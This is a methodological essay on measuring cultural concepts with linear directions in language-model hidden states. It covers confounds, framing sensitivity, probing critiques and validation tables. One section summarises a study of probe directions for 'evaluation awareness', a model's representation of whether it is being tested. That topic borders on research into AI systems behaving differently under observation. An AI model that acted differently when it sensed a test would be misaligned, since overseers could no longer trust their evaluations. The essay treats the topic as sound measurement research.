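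Every pair has the intended difference of 1 in the first number. But the traditional text is also more religious in three pairs and more formal in two, so the average is

v = (1, 0.75, 0.5)

The vector v has length √(1 + 0.5625 + 0.25) ≈ 1.35, so its cosine with the pure category axis (1, 0, 0) is 1/1.35 ≈ 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees. Adding one unit of religious vocabulary moves a text three-quarters as far along v as adding one unit of traditionalism.

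Writing more pairs from the same template doesn't fix this. About three-quarters of the new pairs would again differ in religious vocabulary and half in formality, so the cosine would stay at 0.74.

Different pairs can repair it. Suppose the researcher adds four in which the traditional text is the less religious and less formal one:

(1, −1, 0), (1, −1, −1), (1, 0, −1), (1, −1, 0)

The eight differences average to (1, 0, 0), which is the category axis. In practice, such pairs are awkward to write. One pair might contrast a chatty, secular defence of deferring to one's elders with a solemn, religious argument for ignoring them. Researchers also have to think of religion and formality beforehand, because any feature they don't balance stays in the direction.

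### Changing the framing and nothing else

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much real directions depend on the wording around the examples. The study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of whether someone is testing it. Researchers look for this by taking the average hidden state on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The method doesn't specify how to word the announcement, so each research group picks its own wording.

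Noël wrote six framings that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use. For example, one evaluation framing describes a monitored trial that supervisors are watching, and one ordinary-use framing describes a private chat that nobody records or grades. Noël paired every evaluation framing with every ordinary-use framing, which gave 36 combinations, and used the same task texts in each. Any difference between the 36 resulting directions therefore comes from the framing.

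Across ten open models from four families, two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a framing's direction almost completely, with a cosine of 0.99. Reading only the last token, rather than averaging over tokens, gave nearly the same result, 0.98 within a framing and 0.35 across framings, which suggests that the pattern does not arise simply because long framings dominate the average.

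The framing also changed conclusions about the models. Researchers score each model on how well its direction distinguishes tests from real use in 400 other texts. (The score is the AUROC's greatest distance from 0.5 at any layer.) Two earlier studies had opposite results on whether larger models score higher. On four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found correlations between score and model size from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framings, and both earlier results fall inside this range. Of the 36 combinations of framings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The monitored-trial framing gave +0.94 when paired with a description of an agent midway through a job, and −0.82 when paired with the private chat.

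A correlation over four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the 400 texts in half and computed how steeply the score for each half rose or fell with model size. The slopes for the 36 combinations correlated at 0.87 between halves, after a correction for the smaller number of texts. The trends were therefore mostly reproducible for a given framing, though they differed greatly between framings.

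A classifier that only counted words could sort the 400 texts into their two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël randomly flipped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive one, the meaningless directions this produced still reached 70 to 116% of the scores published in one of the earlier studies. So high scores on these texts are weak evidence that a direction is related to evaluation awareness.

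### Why more items do not help

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to estimate how much a measurement depends on the choices behind it. It divides the variance in a set of scores among everything that varied, here the models, framings, items and their combinations. Someone comparing models wants most of the variance to come from the models, but Noël found that differences among the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of it.

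The generalizability coefficient measures how well a design can compare models:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here k is the number of framings and n is the number of item sets. σ²ₘ is the variance between the models' true averages. σ²ₘf measures how much the differences between models change from one framing to another, σ²ₘᵢ does the same for items, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The formula omits the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that doesn't change the differences between models. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a conventional target.

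Suppose, for illustration, that σ²ₘ = 1, σ²ₘf = 40, σ²ₘᵢ = 4 and σ²ᵣ = 5. With one framing and one item set, the coefficient is 1/50 = 0.02. Using ten item sets barely changes it, to 1/(1 + 40 + 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.024, because σ²ₘf isn't divided by n. Using ten framings instead raises it to 1/(1 + 4 + 4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.11, which is still low but more than five times the starting value.

Noël's data had a similar imbalance, with σ²ₘf about 13 times σ²ₘᵢ. The coefficient for one framing and one item set was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If models differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.80. With the much smaller differences Noël measured, reaching 0.80 would take more items as well as more framings.

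The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only four models. In two other model families, the models' share of the variance was about 3% (Qwen3) and 13% (OLMo-2), so 0.8% is the lowest estimate. The single-framing coefficient in those families was at most 0.26. In every family, though, changing the framing altered the differences between models more than changing the items did.

### From evaluation awareness to culture

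Noël did not test cultural directions, so applying these results to them is an inference. Cultural directions are also computed as a difference of means, so they probably have some of the same problems, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

The variance result applies to comparisons between models, such as a claim that one model separates traditional from progressive text better than another. It provides little evidence about whether a direction ranks speeches correctly within one model. The cosines matter more widely, because every use of a direction depends on where it points.

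Some cultural pairs probably depend less on a single framing than Noël's did. Noël's framings were about fifty words long and were the only difference between the two prompts, which is why a single task was nearly enough to determine the direction. Noël also examined another group's pairs, whose wording varied from item to item. In that set, a direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, while directions from two halves of the set agreed at 0.93. The dilemmas that Dang and colleagues built from the World Values Survey are more like this second set because they cover many situations. But one language model drafted them all, and every pair ends in a choice between two options, so averaging over them can't remove the effects of that format or the drafting model's recurring patterns. Pairs of persona prompts, such as those contrasting a named country with "someone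 with the opposite values", look much more like Noël's framings.

A direct test on culture would take little compute. A researcher could write several traditional and several progressive framings, pair each traditional framing with each progressive one around the same texts, and report the cosines between the resulting directions. Noël's main experiments took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

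### Lessons from word lists

Researchers faced this problem earlier with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. To get a gender direction, they chose "seed" words such as "he" and "she" and subtracted one group's numbers from the other's. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier bias research, six borrowed them from the social sciences, and five picked some by hand.

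Some of the lists contained the stereotypes they were supposed to detect. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". A list for domestic work included "mom", which would make any link between women and housework look stronger. A list of unpleasant words included "poverty" and "jail", so a group would score as unpleasant just because newspapers often mention it alongside poverty.

Antoniak and Mimno also tested whether the choice of list changes results. They measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. The results were similar across lists for reviews of romance novels but varied widely for reviews of history and biography. Two researchers using different lists could therefore have reached different conclusions about whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than another.

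Another method finds the main direction among the differences within pairs, so its result can also depend on how the words are paired. Antoniak and Mimno found that pairs such as man–woman and he–she gave one clear direction in New York Times articles, but it disappeared when they shuffled the partners. With word pairs for social class, the shuffled pairs produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the one from the intended pairs. A difference of means avoids this particular problem, because shuffling the partners leaves both averages unchanged.

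In 2023, the sociologists Boutyline and Johnston proposed finding weak pairs with PairDir, a measure of how close to parallel the differences within the pairs are. They report that it explained the accuracy of directions better than other reliability measures did. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to the software package text2map, applies PairDir to a soft-to-hard direction made from eight word pairs. The pair soft–hard scores 0.30, but delicate–dense scores about zero, so its difference has almost nothing in common with the others. To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried each of roughly 100,000 words and then read through the 100 with the highest scores. The reading is needed because a high-scoring word may not have the right meaning. In the guide's small demonstration with 100 random words, the best partner for "dense" was "vomitous", with a score of only 0.06.

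Parallel differences are good evidence that the pairs share something, but it may not be what the researcher meant to measure. In the worked example, the average cosine is 0.74 between the four original differences and only 0.38 between the eight balanced ones, yet only the balanced set gives exactly the right direction. A researcher who dropped pairs to make the rest more parallel could easily discard the ones that corrected for religion and formality. Measures of parallelism work best for finding faulty pairs in an already balanced set.

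### Prompted and spontaneous values

Han and colleagues compared two ways to compute directions for the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. These values, which include tradition and conformity, are much closer to culture than evaluation awareness is. In the "intrinsic" condition, the model answered user questions with no instruction about values. In the "prompted" condition, the researchers first instructed it to prioritise one of the ten values. For each condition, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers subtracted one group's average from the other's.

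The two directions for the same value overlapped but were not identical. Han and colleagues tested how much the differences mattered by removing from each direction the part that lay along the other, then steering a Qwen model with what was left. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
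|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the part along the prompted direction | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the part along the intrinsic direction | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the two directions left the prompted direction with 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the intrinsic direction with 27%. In free-form answers, each kept about half of its effect. So the prompted direction contains something extra that mostly affects how the model fills in a questionnaire.

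That extra part seems to be a tendency to follow instructions. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The ten resulting vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.48, although the values include opposites such as power and benevolence. Steering along their average also made models follow instructions unrelated to values, such as one specifying which gender to use in a translation.

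The way the researchers sorted the answers probably explains this. When the instruction is to prioritise tradition, an answer that expresses tradition also follows the instruction, so the subtraction can't separate expressing tradition from following the instruction. The researchers used five templates, with 100 definitions of the value for each, but varying the wording couldn't remove the effect because every template was an instruction.

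The prompted directions also stayed closer to the wording of the prompts. Text steered toward achievement with the prompted direction often used "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while frequent words under the intrinsic direction included "work" and "project". The intrinsic construction therefore looks better for measuring how a model processes ordinary text, though its differences in topic remain a problem.

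### Changing one value at a time

Mittal and colleagues got very different directions from the same models by changing only how they built the pairs. They used 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation, and workplace scenarios that each involve several of them. In the simpler construction, one response upheld all of a scenario's values and the other violated them all. They computed each value's direction by averaging over the scenarios that involved it. The 21 directions were almost the same, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models, and mostly captured the general difference between complying and violating.

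In the second construction, the model answered each scenario twice, once with a prompt that listed all the relevant values and once with a prompt that left one out. Mittal and colleagues kept a pair only if another language model judged that just the response to the full list complied with the omitted value, and that both responses complied with at least half of the others. The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi.

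Some of this drop may be noise. Only 384 of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs survived for Qwen, about 18 per value, and random errors in directions with thousands of dimensions also push their cosines toward zero. Comparing the directions computed from two halves of each value's pairs would show how much of the separation is real. The separation also didn't let Mittal and colleagues control each value independently. When they steered toward one value at a time, compliance with that value fell on average in Qwen and Mistral. In Phi it rose, but by less than half the average change in the other values.

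Pairs about culture can follow the first construction too. If the "traditional" texts are all devout, patriotic and deferential, the directions for religiosity, patriotism and deference will be nearly the same. That would look like evidence that the model groups these traits together, when the grouping came from the person who wrote the pairs. Pairs that combine cultural and economic views are especially likely to mislead, because the two are nearly unrelated among people in most countries.

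### What survives a change of framing

A cosine of 0.37 still shows that Noël's framings had something in common, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Noël estimated that 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all 36 combinations, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% was specific to the framing that described ordinary use.

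The 0.37 slightly overstates the common part, because 180 of the 630 comparisons are between directions that share one of their two framings. Directions that share neither framing should have a cosine of about 0.27, and each direction should have a cosine of about √0.27 ≈ 0.52 with the common part. If the remaining parts are unrelated to one another, the average of ten directions with no framings in common would have a cosine of about 0.89 with the common part. So a researcher can recover the common part fairly well with a modest amount of extra writing.

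Han and colleagues offer some evidence that a shared part can be meaningful. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with similar values near each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The parts shared by the intrinsic and prompted directions roughly reproduced this arrangement, and the parts that differed did not. The overlap is therefore unlikely to be accidental. But GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers using Schwartz's definitions, and it would tend to match the same answers to values with similar definitions. Some of the circular arrangement could therefore come from the definitions.

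Averaging over framings also removes only what differs between them. If every template for "traditional" uses religious vocabulary, because every author thinks of tradition that way, averaging won't remove it. In the worked example, varying the templates might cancel the formality and leave the religion, giving (1, 0.75, 0). The cosine with the category would then rise only from 0.74 to 0.80, however many templates the researcher added.

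## Separating the category from attributes that travel with it

Religious vocabulary that remains in a direction after averaging is hard to detect from accuracy alone, because traditional texts tend to be more religious in new samples too.

### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein's comparison of a clean score with a mixed one is easy to apply to religious vocabulary. Let T be 1 for a traditional text and 0 for a progressive one, let N be 1 if the text uses religious vocabulary and 0 if it doesn't, and let the mixed score be T + 0.6N:

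| Text | T | N | Clean score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular, progressive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Religious, progressive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Secular, traditional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Religious, traditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 1, but adding religious vocabulary to a text raises only the mixed one, by 0.6.

This matters when researchers average the scores. Suppose half the editorials in each of two newspapers are traditional, but 90% of editorials in the first paper use religious vocabulary, compared with 10% in the second. The mixed score averages 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 for the first paper and 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56 for the second. The first paper looks far more traditional, even though the score ranks every editorial correctly.

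Test data in which an attribute is correlated with the category can hide worse mixtures of the two. Suppose 90% of traditional texts and 10% of progressive texts are religious. A score that measures only religious vocabulary has an AUROC of 0.90. The score T + 1.5N, which gives religion (N) more weight than the category (T), reaches 0.99, because it misranks only pairs of a secular traditional text and a religious progressive one, which make up 1 in 100 pairs. If half the texts at each pole were religious, the same score would reach only 0.75.

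### Likely nuisances and how to isolate them

The table lists attributes that probably appear alongside "traditional" or "Eastern" in ordinary text. For each attribute, it gives an invented edit that should leave the text's position along the cultural direction unchanged.

| Attribute | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | "Our grandparents taught us that parents come first." | "Our priests taught us that parents come first." |
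| National wealth | "She fetched water from the well, then asked her father's permission to marry." | "She filled a glass at the kitchen tap, then asked her father's permission to marry." |
| Language | An English editorial | A translation, with a second translator checking that the position survived |
| Formality | "One ought to defer to one's elders." | "You should just listen to your elders." |
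| Place names | "Families in Osaka decide this together." | "Families in Denver decide this together." |
| Approval or disapproval | "Happily, many people still honour the old customs." | "Sadly, few people still honour the old customs." |

Wealth is on the list because it is correlated with the values themselves. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), populations become more secular and self-expressive as they become more prosperous. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, which used surveys from 65 societies, also linked economic development to shifts away from absolute norms. Text from richer countries will therefore tend to contain both progressive positions and signs of wealth, such as kitchen taps, and a direction could pick up either.

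Both sentences in the last row favour the old customs, but one is cheerful and the other is gloomy. An author who dislikes tradition might write gloomy traditional texts throughout, and the direction would then partly measure mood. Place names need extra care on the East–West axis because the "Eastern" pole may mean little more than "not American".

None of these edits changes only what it is meant to change. Replacing grandparents with priests, for example, also replaces family authority with institutional authority. Researchers therefore need several versions of each edit, made to texts from both poles. They also need placebo edits, which make an irrelevant change such as replacing a neutral word with a synonym, to measure how much the score moves when a text changes at all.

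### Earlier critiques of probing

Researchers have worried about accurate probes for years, at first because a probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and trained probes to predict these labels from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

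A linear probe got 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached its accuracy on the real labels mostly by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task was unlike language because it always gave "love" the same label, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb.

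Researchers still use control tasks, and they now often design them to test for a specific confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it recover a correct answer. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat the control probes by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.

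Researchers could adapt this to culture by shuffling the traditional and progressive labels separately among religious texts and among secular texts. A probe that beat this control would be detecting something besides religion, but its score could still partly reflect religion, since T + 0.6N would easily beat the control too.

A model may also hold information it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with that task, yet a probe recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the word embeddings the models started with, since the figures fell to about 63% when the embeddings started from random values. In another experiment, a probe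 could detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random into half the training strings.

A direction that captures information the model does not use may still work for scoring editorials. But the lack of use weakens the stronger claim that the direction shows how the model organises the category.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, came closest to addressing the problem with cultural directions. They proved that a probe can put weight on a correlated attribute even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on perfectly separable data.

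A small example shows why this happens. Suppose each text has two scores, support for tradition and religiosity. The traditional texts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the progressive texts are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Support for tradition alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1. Weighting both scores equally separates them with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so a margin-maximising probe uses both, even though religiosity matches the category only in the two mildest texts and averages zero in each group. The difference of means is (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0), which contains no religiosity. This is the usual way of computing a direction, and it avoids the problem here, but it would include religiosity whenever the two groups differed in average religiosity.

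Kumar and colleagues also tested a common remedy, in which researchers train a probe for the unwanted concept, delete its direction from the hidden states, and repeat. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a correct deletion should have left accuracy unchanged. On a sentence-inference dataset, accuracy fell to chance whenever the task and concept labels were correlated. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%. A researcher who uses this method to remove religion could also remove much of "traditional."

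### Equally accurate probes, edited texts

Klein measured how much probes with the same accuracy can differ in what they track. The experiments, from November 2026, used hidden states from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four combinations of target and nuisance:

- **Restaurant reviews:** the target is sentiment about the service and the nuisance is sentiment about the food.
- **Biographies:** the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance is gender.
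- **Amazon reviews, negation:** the target is negative sentiment and the nuisance is words such as "not" and "never".
- **Amazon reviews, first person:** the target is the same, but the nuisance is whether the writer refers to themselves.

For each combination, Klein trained 70 ordinary probes using several methods at seven layers. The nuisance matched the target in 90% of texts in the correlated training data and in 50% in the decorrelated data. Klein then used versions of the test texts edited to change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had rewritten the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset, and a language model made the other edits, for instance by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models checked each pair without being told which text was edited, and the main results use only edits that both accepted. They accepted 93% of gender edits but only 41% of food edits.

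Klein measures nuisance sensitivity as the average change in score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the two target classes' average scores. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means the edit moves the score as far as switching class would. The mixed score T + 0.6N has a sensitivity of 0.6.

The table shows results under correlated training, with Qwen before the slash and Gemma after it. The first column of numbers covers probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, with a margin of 0.01.

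| Target / nuisance | Range among equally accurate probes | Most accurate probe | Chosen on conflict texts | Same, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.54–0.83 / 0.25–0.63 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.09–0.42 / 0.11–0.33 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.03–0.12 / 0.02–0.11 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
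| Sentiment / first person | 0.11–0.22 / 0.06–0.25 | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

With some of the best Qwen probes, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score more than 80% of the way to the other class. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06, so editing alone doesn't explain the larger effects. Accuracy didn't reliably predict this sensitivity among competitive probes, where the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting and model.

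Convergent evidence also did not show whether a probe had separated service from food. When an edit changed the sentiment about service, the best restaurant probes all responded roughly as they should, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The two Amazon settings show that a researcher's sample can create a dependence that ordinary language doesn't contain. In natural reviews, negation goes with negative sentiment, while first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Yet after training on data that linked each nuisance to sentiment equally strongly, typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. For cultural directions, checking whether traditional people really are more formal is therefore not enough, because the traditional examples in the sample may be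 more formal even if the people aren't.

Decorrelated training removed most of the directional effect. The best probes stayed within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and first-person wording. The effect was harder to remove for food, where Qwen's best probes still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. This is partly because the model's own directions for food and service sentiment overlapped, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Balanced examples can't make two attributes independent if the model represents them with overlapping directions. Religion and tradition may well overlap too.

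Klein also tried two remedies that need nuisance labels but no edited texts. The first was to choose the probe that best ranks conflict texts, in which target and nuisance disagree, such as a review that praises the service and criticises the food. This reduced sensitivity wherever it had been substantial and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. The second was to compute the average difference between texts with and without the nuisance within each target class, erase those directions, and then train a probe. Because the texts being compared have the same target label, this avoids much of the problem that Kumar and colleagues found. Including the erased probes among the candidates reduced sensitivity further and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average, although a sensitivity of 0.34 remained for food in Qwen.

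None of the four settings is a cultural axis, so applying the numbers to "traditional" or "Western" is a guess. The general mechanism should still apply, since Klein's probes included differences of means and cultural examples often have correlated attributes. Carefully matched contrast pairs might work better than Klein's unpaired training texts, though careless pairs could work worse.

The case closest to culture is in an appendix, where the probes' target was toxicity in online comments and the nuisance attribute was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two were correlated in the training data, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. But the judges rejected most of the edits that swapped one group for another, because the swap changed what the comment claimed. For example, a sentence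 about a baker discriminating against a gay couple means something different if the couple is straight. Cultural texts will often have this problem, since who holds a view and where they live can be part of the claim.

### What data alone cannot settle

One might hope that a big enough model, trained on enough text, would separate tradition from religion by itself. Li and colleagues argue that there is no guarantee of this. Suppose two independent hidden factors, c for the category and z for the nuisance, generate all texts, and both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

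c′ = (c + z)/√2 and z′ = (z − c)/√2

c′ and z′ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A process that starts from c′ and z′, rotates them back into c and z, and then writes the text would produce the same texts, equally often, as one that starts from c and z. So no amount of text could show whether the "real" factor is c or the mixture c′.

The argument assumes that learning uses no labels (contrast pairs do supply labels), that the factors have this bell-shaped distribution, and that the category and nuisance start out separate. If each factor took only two values, rotating the factors would recognisably change their distribution, so this simple version of the argument would fail. More complicated transformations could still hide the factors.

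Li and colleagues propose a Construct Validity Protocol with three phases. Researchers first write down what the construct includes and excludes, list the main nuisances, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then design the measure to reduce the influence of those nuisances. Finally, they report the measure's stability, its agreement with an independent measure, and whether the nuisances explain the score. They can also compare known groups and predict outside outcomes.

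One of the design options, counterfactual neutralisation, scores a text and then subtracts the score of a rewrite that keeps the topic and style but removes the position. With the mixed score T + 0.6N, a religious traditional text scores 1.6 and its neutral rewrite scores 0.6, which leaves the correct 1.0. But if the rewriter removes the religious vocabulary along with the position, the rewrite scores 0 and the 0.6 error remains.

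Li and colleagues tried part of the protocol on gratitude in online comments. The score was fairly stable across eight versions of the pipeline, with an agreement of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But features describing a comment's topic explained 78% of the score's variance, which is a warning sign under the protocol. Together with measures of length and style, these features also predicted the human gratitude labels with an AUROC of 0.966. This is expected, because the topic features were computed from word frequencies and people usually express gratitude with words like "thanks". Removing the influence of these supposed nuisance features from the score would therefore also have removed much of the gratitude it was meant to measure.

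They also reviewed 17 influential papers that measured social concepts in text. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity, 11 made partial attempts, and 6 offered nothing substantial.

### A multitrait-multimethod table

Psychologists can present this evidence in a single table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The table below shows invented correlations for traditionalism (T), religiosity (R) and formality (F) in a set of speeches. The methods are directions in a model's hidden states (dir), ratings by people (hum), and ratings the same model gives when asked (ask).

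| | T-dir | R-dir | F-dir | T-hum | R-hum | F-hum | T-ask | R-ask | F-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-dir | (.95) | | | | | | | | |
| R-dir | .67 | (.95) | | | | | | | |
| F-dir | .22 | .20 | (.93) | | | | | | |
| T-hum | **.53** | .34 | .12 | (.85) | | | | | |
| R-hum | .65 | **.72** | .13 | .42 | (.90) | | | | |
| F-hum | .14 | .13 | **.56** | .18 | .18 | (.80) | | | |
| T-ask | **.50** | .32 | .11 | **.68** | .36 | .13 | (.90) | | |
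| R-ask | .62 | **.68** | .12 | .36 | **.77** | .14 | .50 | (.92) | |
| F-ask | .13 | .11 | **.49** | .12 | .13 | **.56** | .27 | .28 | (.88) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and the bold ones are correlations between different measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske give four rules for reading such a table.

1. The bold values should be clearly above zero and reasonably large. They all are, and a researcher who reported only the .53 between T-dir and T-hum would probably call the direction a success.
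2. Each bold value should exceed the correlations that either of its two measures has with a different trait measured by the other method. T-dir fails, because it correlates .53 with human ratings of traditionalism but .65 with human ratings of religiosity. It fails against the model's ratings too, at .50 and .62.
3. Each bold value should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. T-dir fails again, because it correlates .67 with R-dir.
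4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout. They do, since traditionalism and religiosity always have the strongest link. Passing this rule clearly doesn't rescue T-dir.

In the table, human ratings of traditionalism and religiosity correlate at only .42, and the model's ratings of traditionalism agree with people's at .68. People and the model can both distinguish the two traits when asked, so the flaw is in T-dir. The example builds in this flaw by giving T-dir a weight of 0.55 on religiosity and only 0.35 on traditionalism.

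Real tests have failed in this way. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from the 1930s in which three subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, and more strongly with subtests of general mental alertness. The data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original rules include no significance tests and ignore measurement error. They correct the correlations for this error and test each rule formally. A rough correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It raises the T-dir correlations from .53 to .59 and from .65 to .70, so unreliable human ratings don't explain the failure.

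The choice of methods and traits limits what a table like this can show. Two of the methods here rely on the same language model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Campbell and Fiske also warn that the table can only show that a measure differs from the traits it includes. For example, T-dir's low correlations with formality don't show whether it differs from national wealth.

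### When the nuisance may be part of the category

Inglehart and Welzel treat religion as part of "traditional", as their survey questions about God and religious faith show, but all these tests assume it is not. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes the axis as a contrast between the values of religious and secular societies, and adds family ties and deference to authority. A researcher who erases religion from a direction and compares the result with this axis has removed from the direction part of what the axis measures. In Messick's terms, this exchanges construct-irrelevant variance for construct underrepresentation.

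Suppose traditionalism is the average of deference to custom and religiosity, each running from 0 to 1. A secular speech about obeying one's parents has deference 1 and religiosity 0, so it scores 0.5. A devout sermon in favour of ordaining women has deference 0 and religiosity 1, so it also scores 0.5. Erasing religiosity leaves only deference, so the speech then scores highest and the sermon lowest. In the toy example at the start, the direction placed a similar sermon on the traditional side of the midpoint, which counted as an error. If the definition includes religiosity, the sermon should score near the middle, and a direction that ignored its faith would be wrong.

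No experiment can decide between these definitions. Campbell and Fiske observe that the line between trait and method depends on what the test's designer intends, and Klein's procedure likewise requires the researcher to name the nuisance first. An overlap between the model's two directions wouldn't settle the question either. It would show that the model represents religion and tradition similarly, perhaps only because they often occur together in its training text.

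In ordinary usage, a Confucian defence of filial duty that never mentions a god is still traditional, while a devout argument for radical equality is hard to call traditional without qualification. Religion therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a text to be traditional. This suggests treating it as one component among several, although competent users of the word could reasonably weight it differently. The case for treating wealth, formality and mood as nuisances is much stronger, since few people would say that gloom makes a text more traditional.

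Religious vocabulary is also distinct from religious commitment. An atheist's attack on the church may mention God in every sentence, but a high "traditional" score for it would be a mistake under either definition. Researchers can therefore always treat vocabulary as a nuisance variable. The choice of definition matters only for commitment, such as the belief that scripture should guide the law.

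A researcher who excludes commitment should give the direction a narrower name, such as "deference to custom and authority", and show that religious edits don't change the score. A researcher who includes it should expect those edits to change the score, by 0.5 in the example, and should also check that the score responds to deference in secular texts.

It is often better to compute separate directions for religiosity, deference and national pride and combine them with published weights. Critics could then change the weights without rebuilding the measure. This works only if the component directions are distinct, unlike the nearly identical ones that Mittal and colleagues first computed. Each component therefore needs contrast pairs that hold the others fixed.

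## How far directions agree with human ratings, votes and value surveys

Researchers have found directions that agree with legislators' votes, ratings of everyday words and the way human values relate to one another. A direction that captured only the wording of its examples would be unlikely to match such independent data about people, so this agreement is the best evidence so far that directions reflect organised structure in a model.

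The approach predates today's language models. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans argued that differences between word embeddings, such as "rich" minus "poor", recover cultural dimensions including class, gender and status. The angles between these dimensions measure how much they overlap, and an overlap between wealth and another attribute can show what a society treats as a marker of class. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), Kozlowski and Boutyline cite later work that used such angles to track how the association between gender and intelligence changed in American print media.

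### Legislators' votes

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used DW-NOMINATE scores as the human data, which political scientists compute from legislators' recorded votes. The scoring method uses a statistical model to place legislators who vote alike close together, and its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

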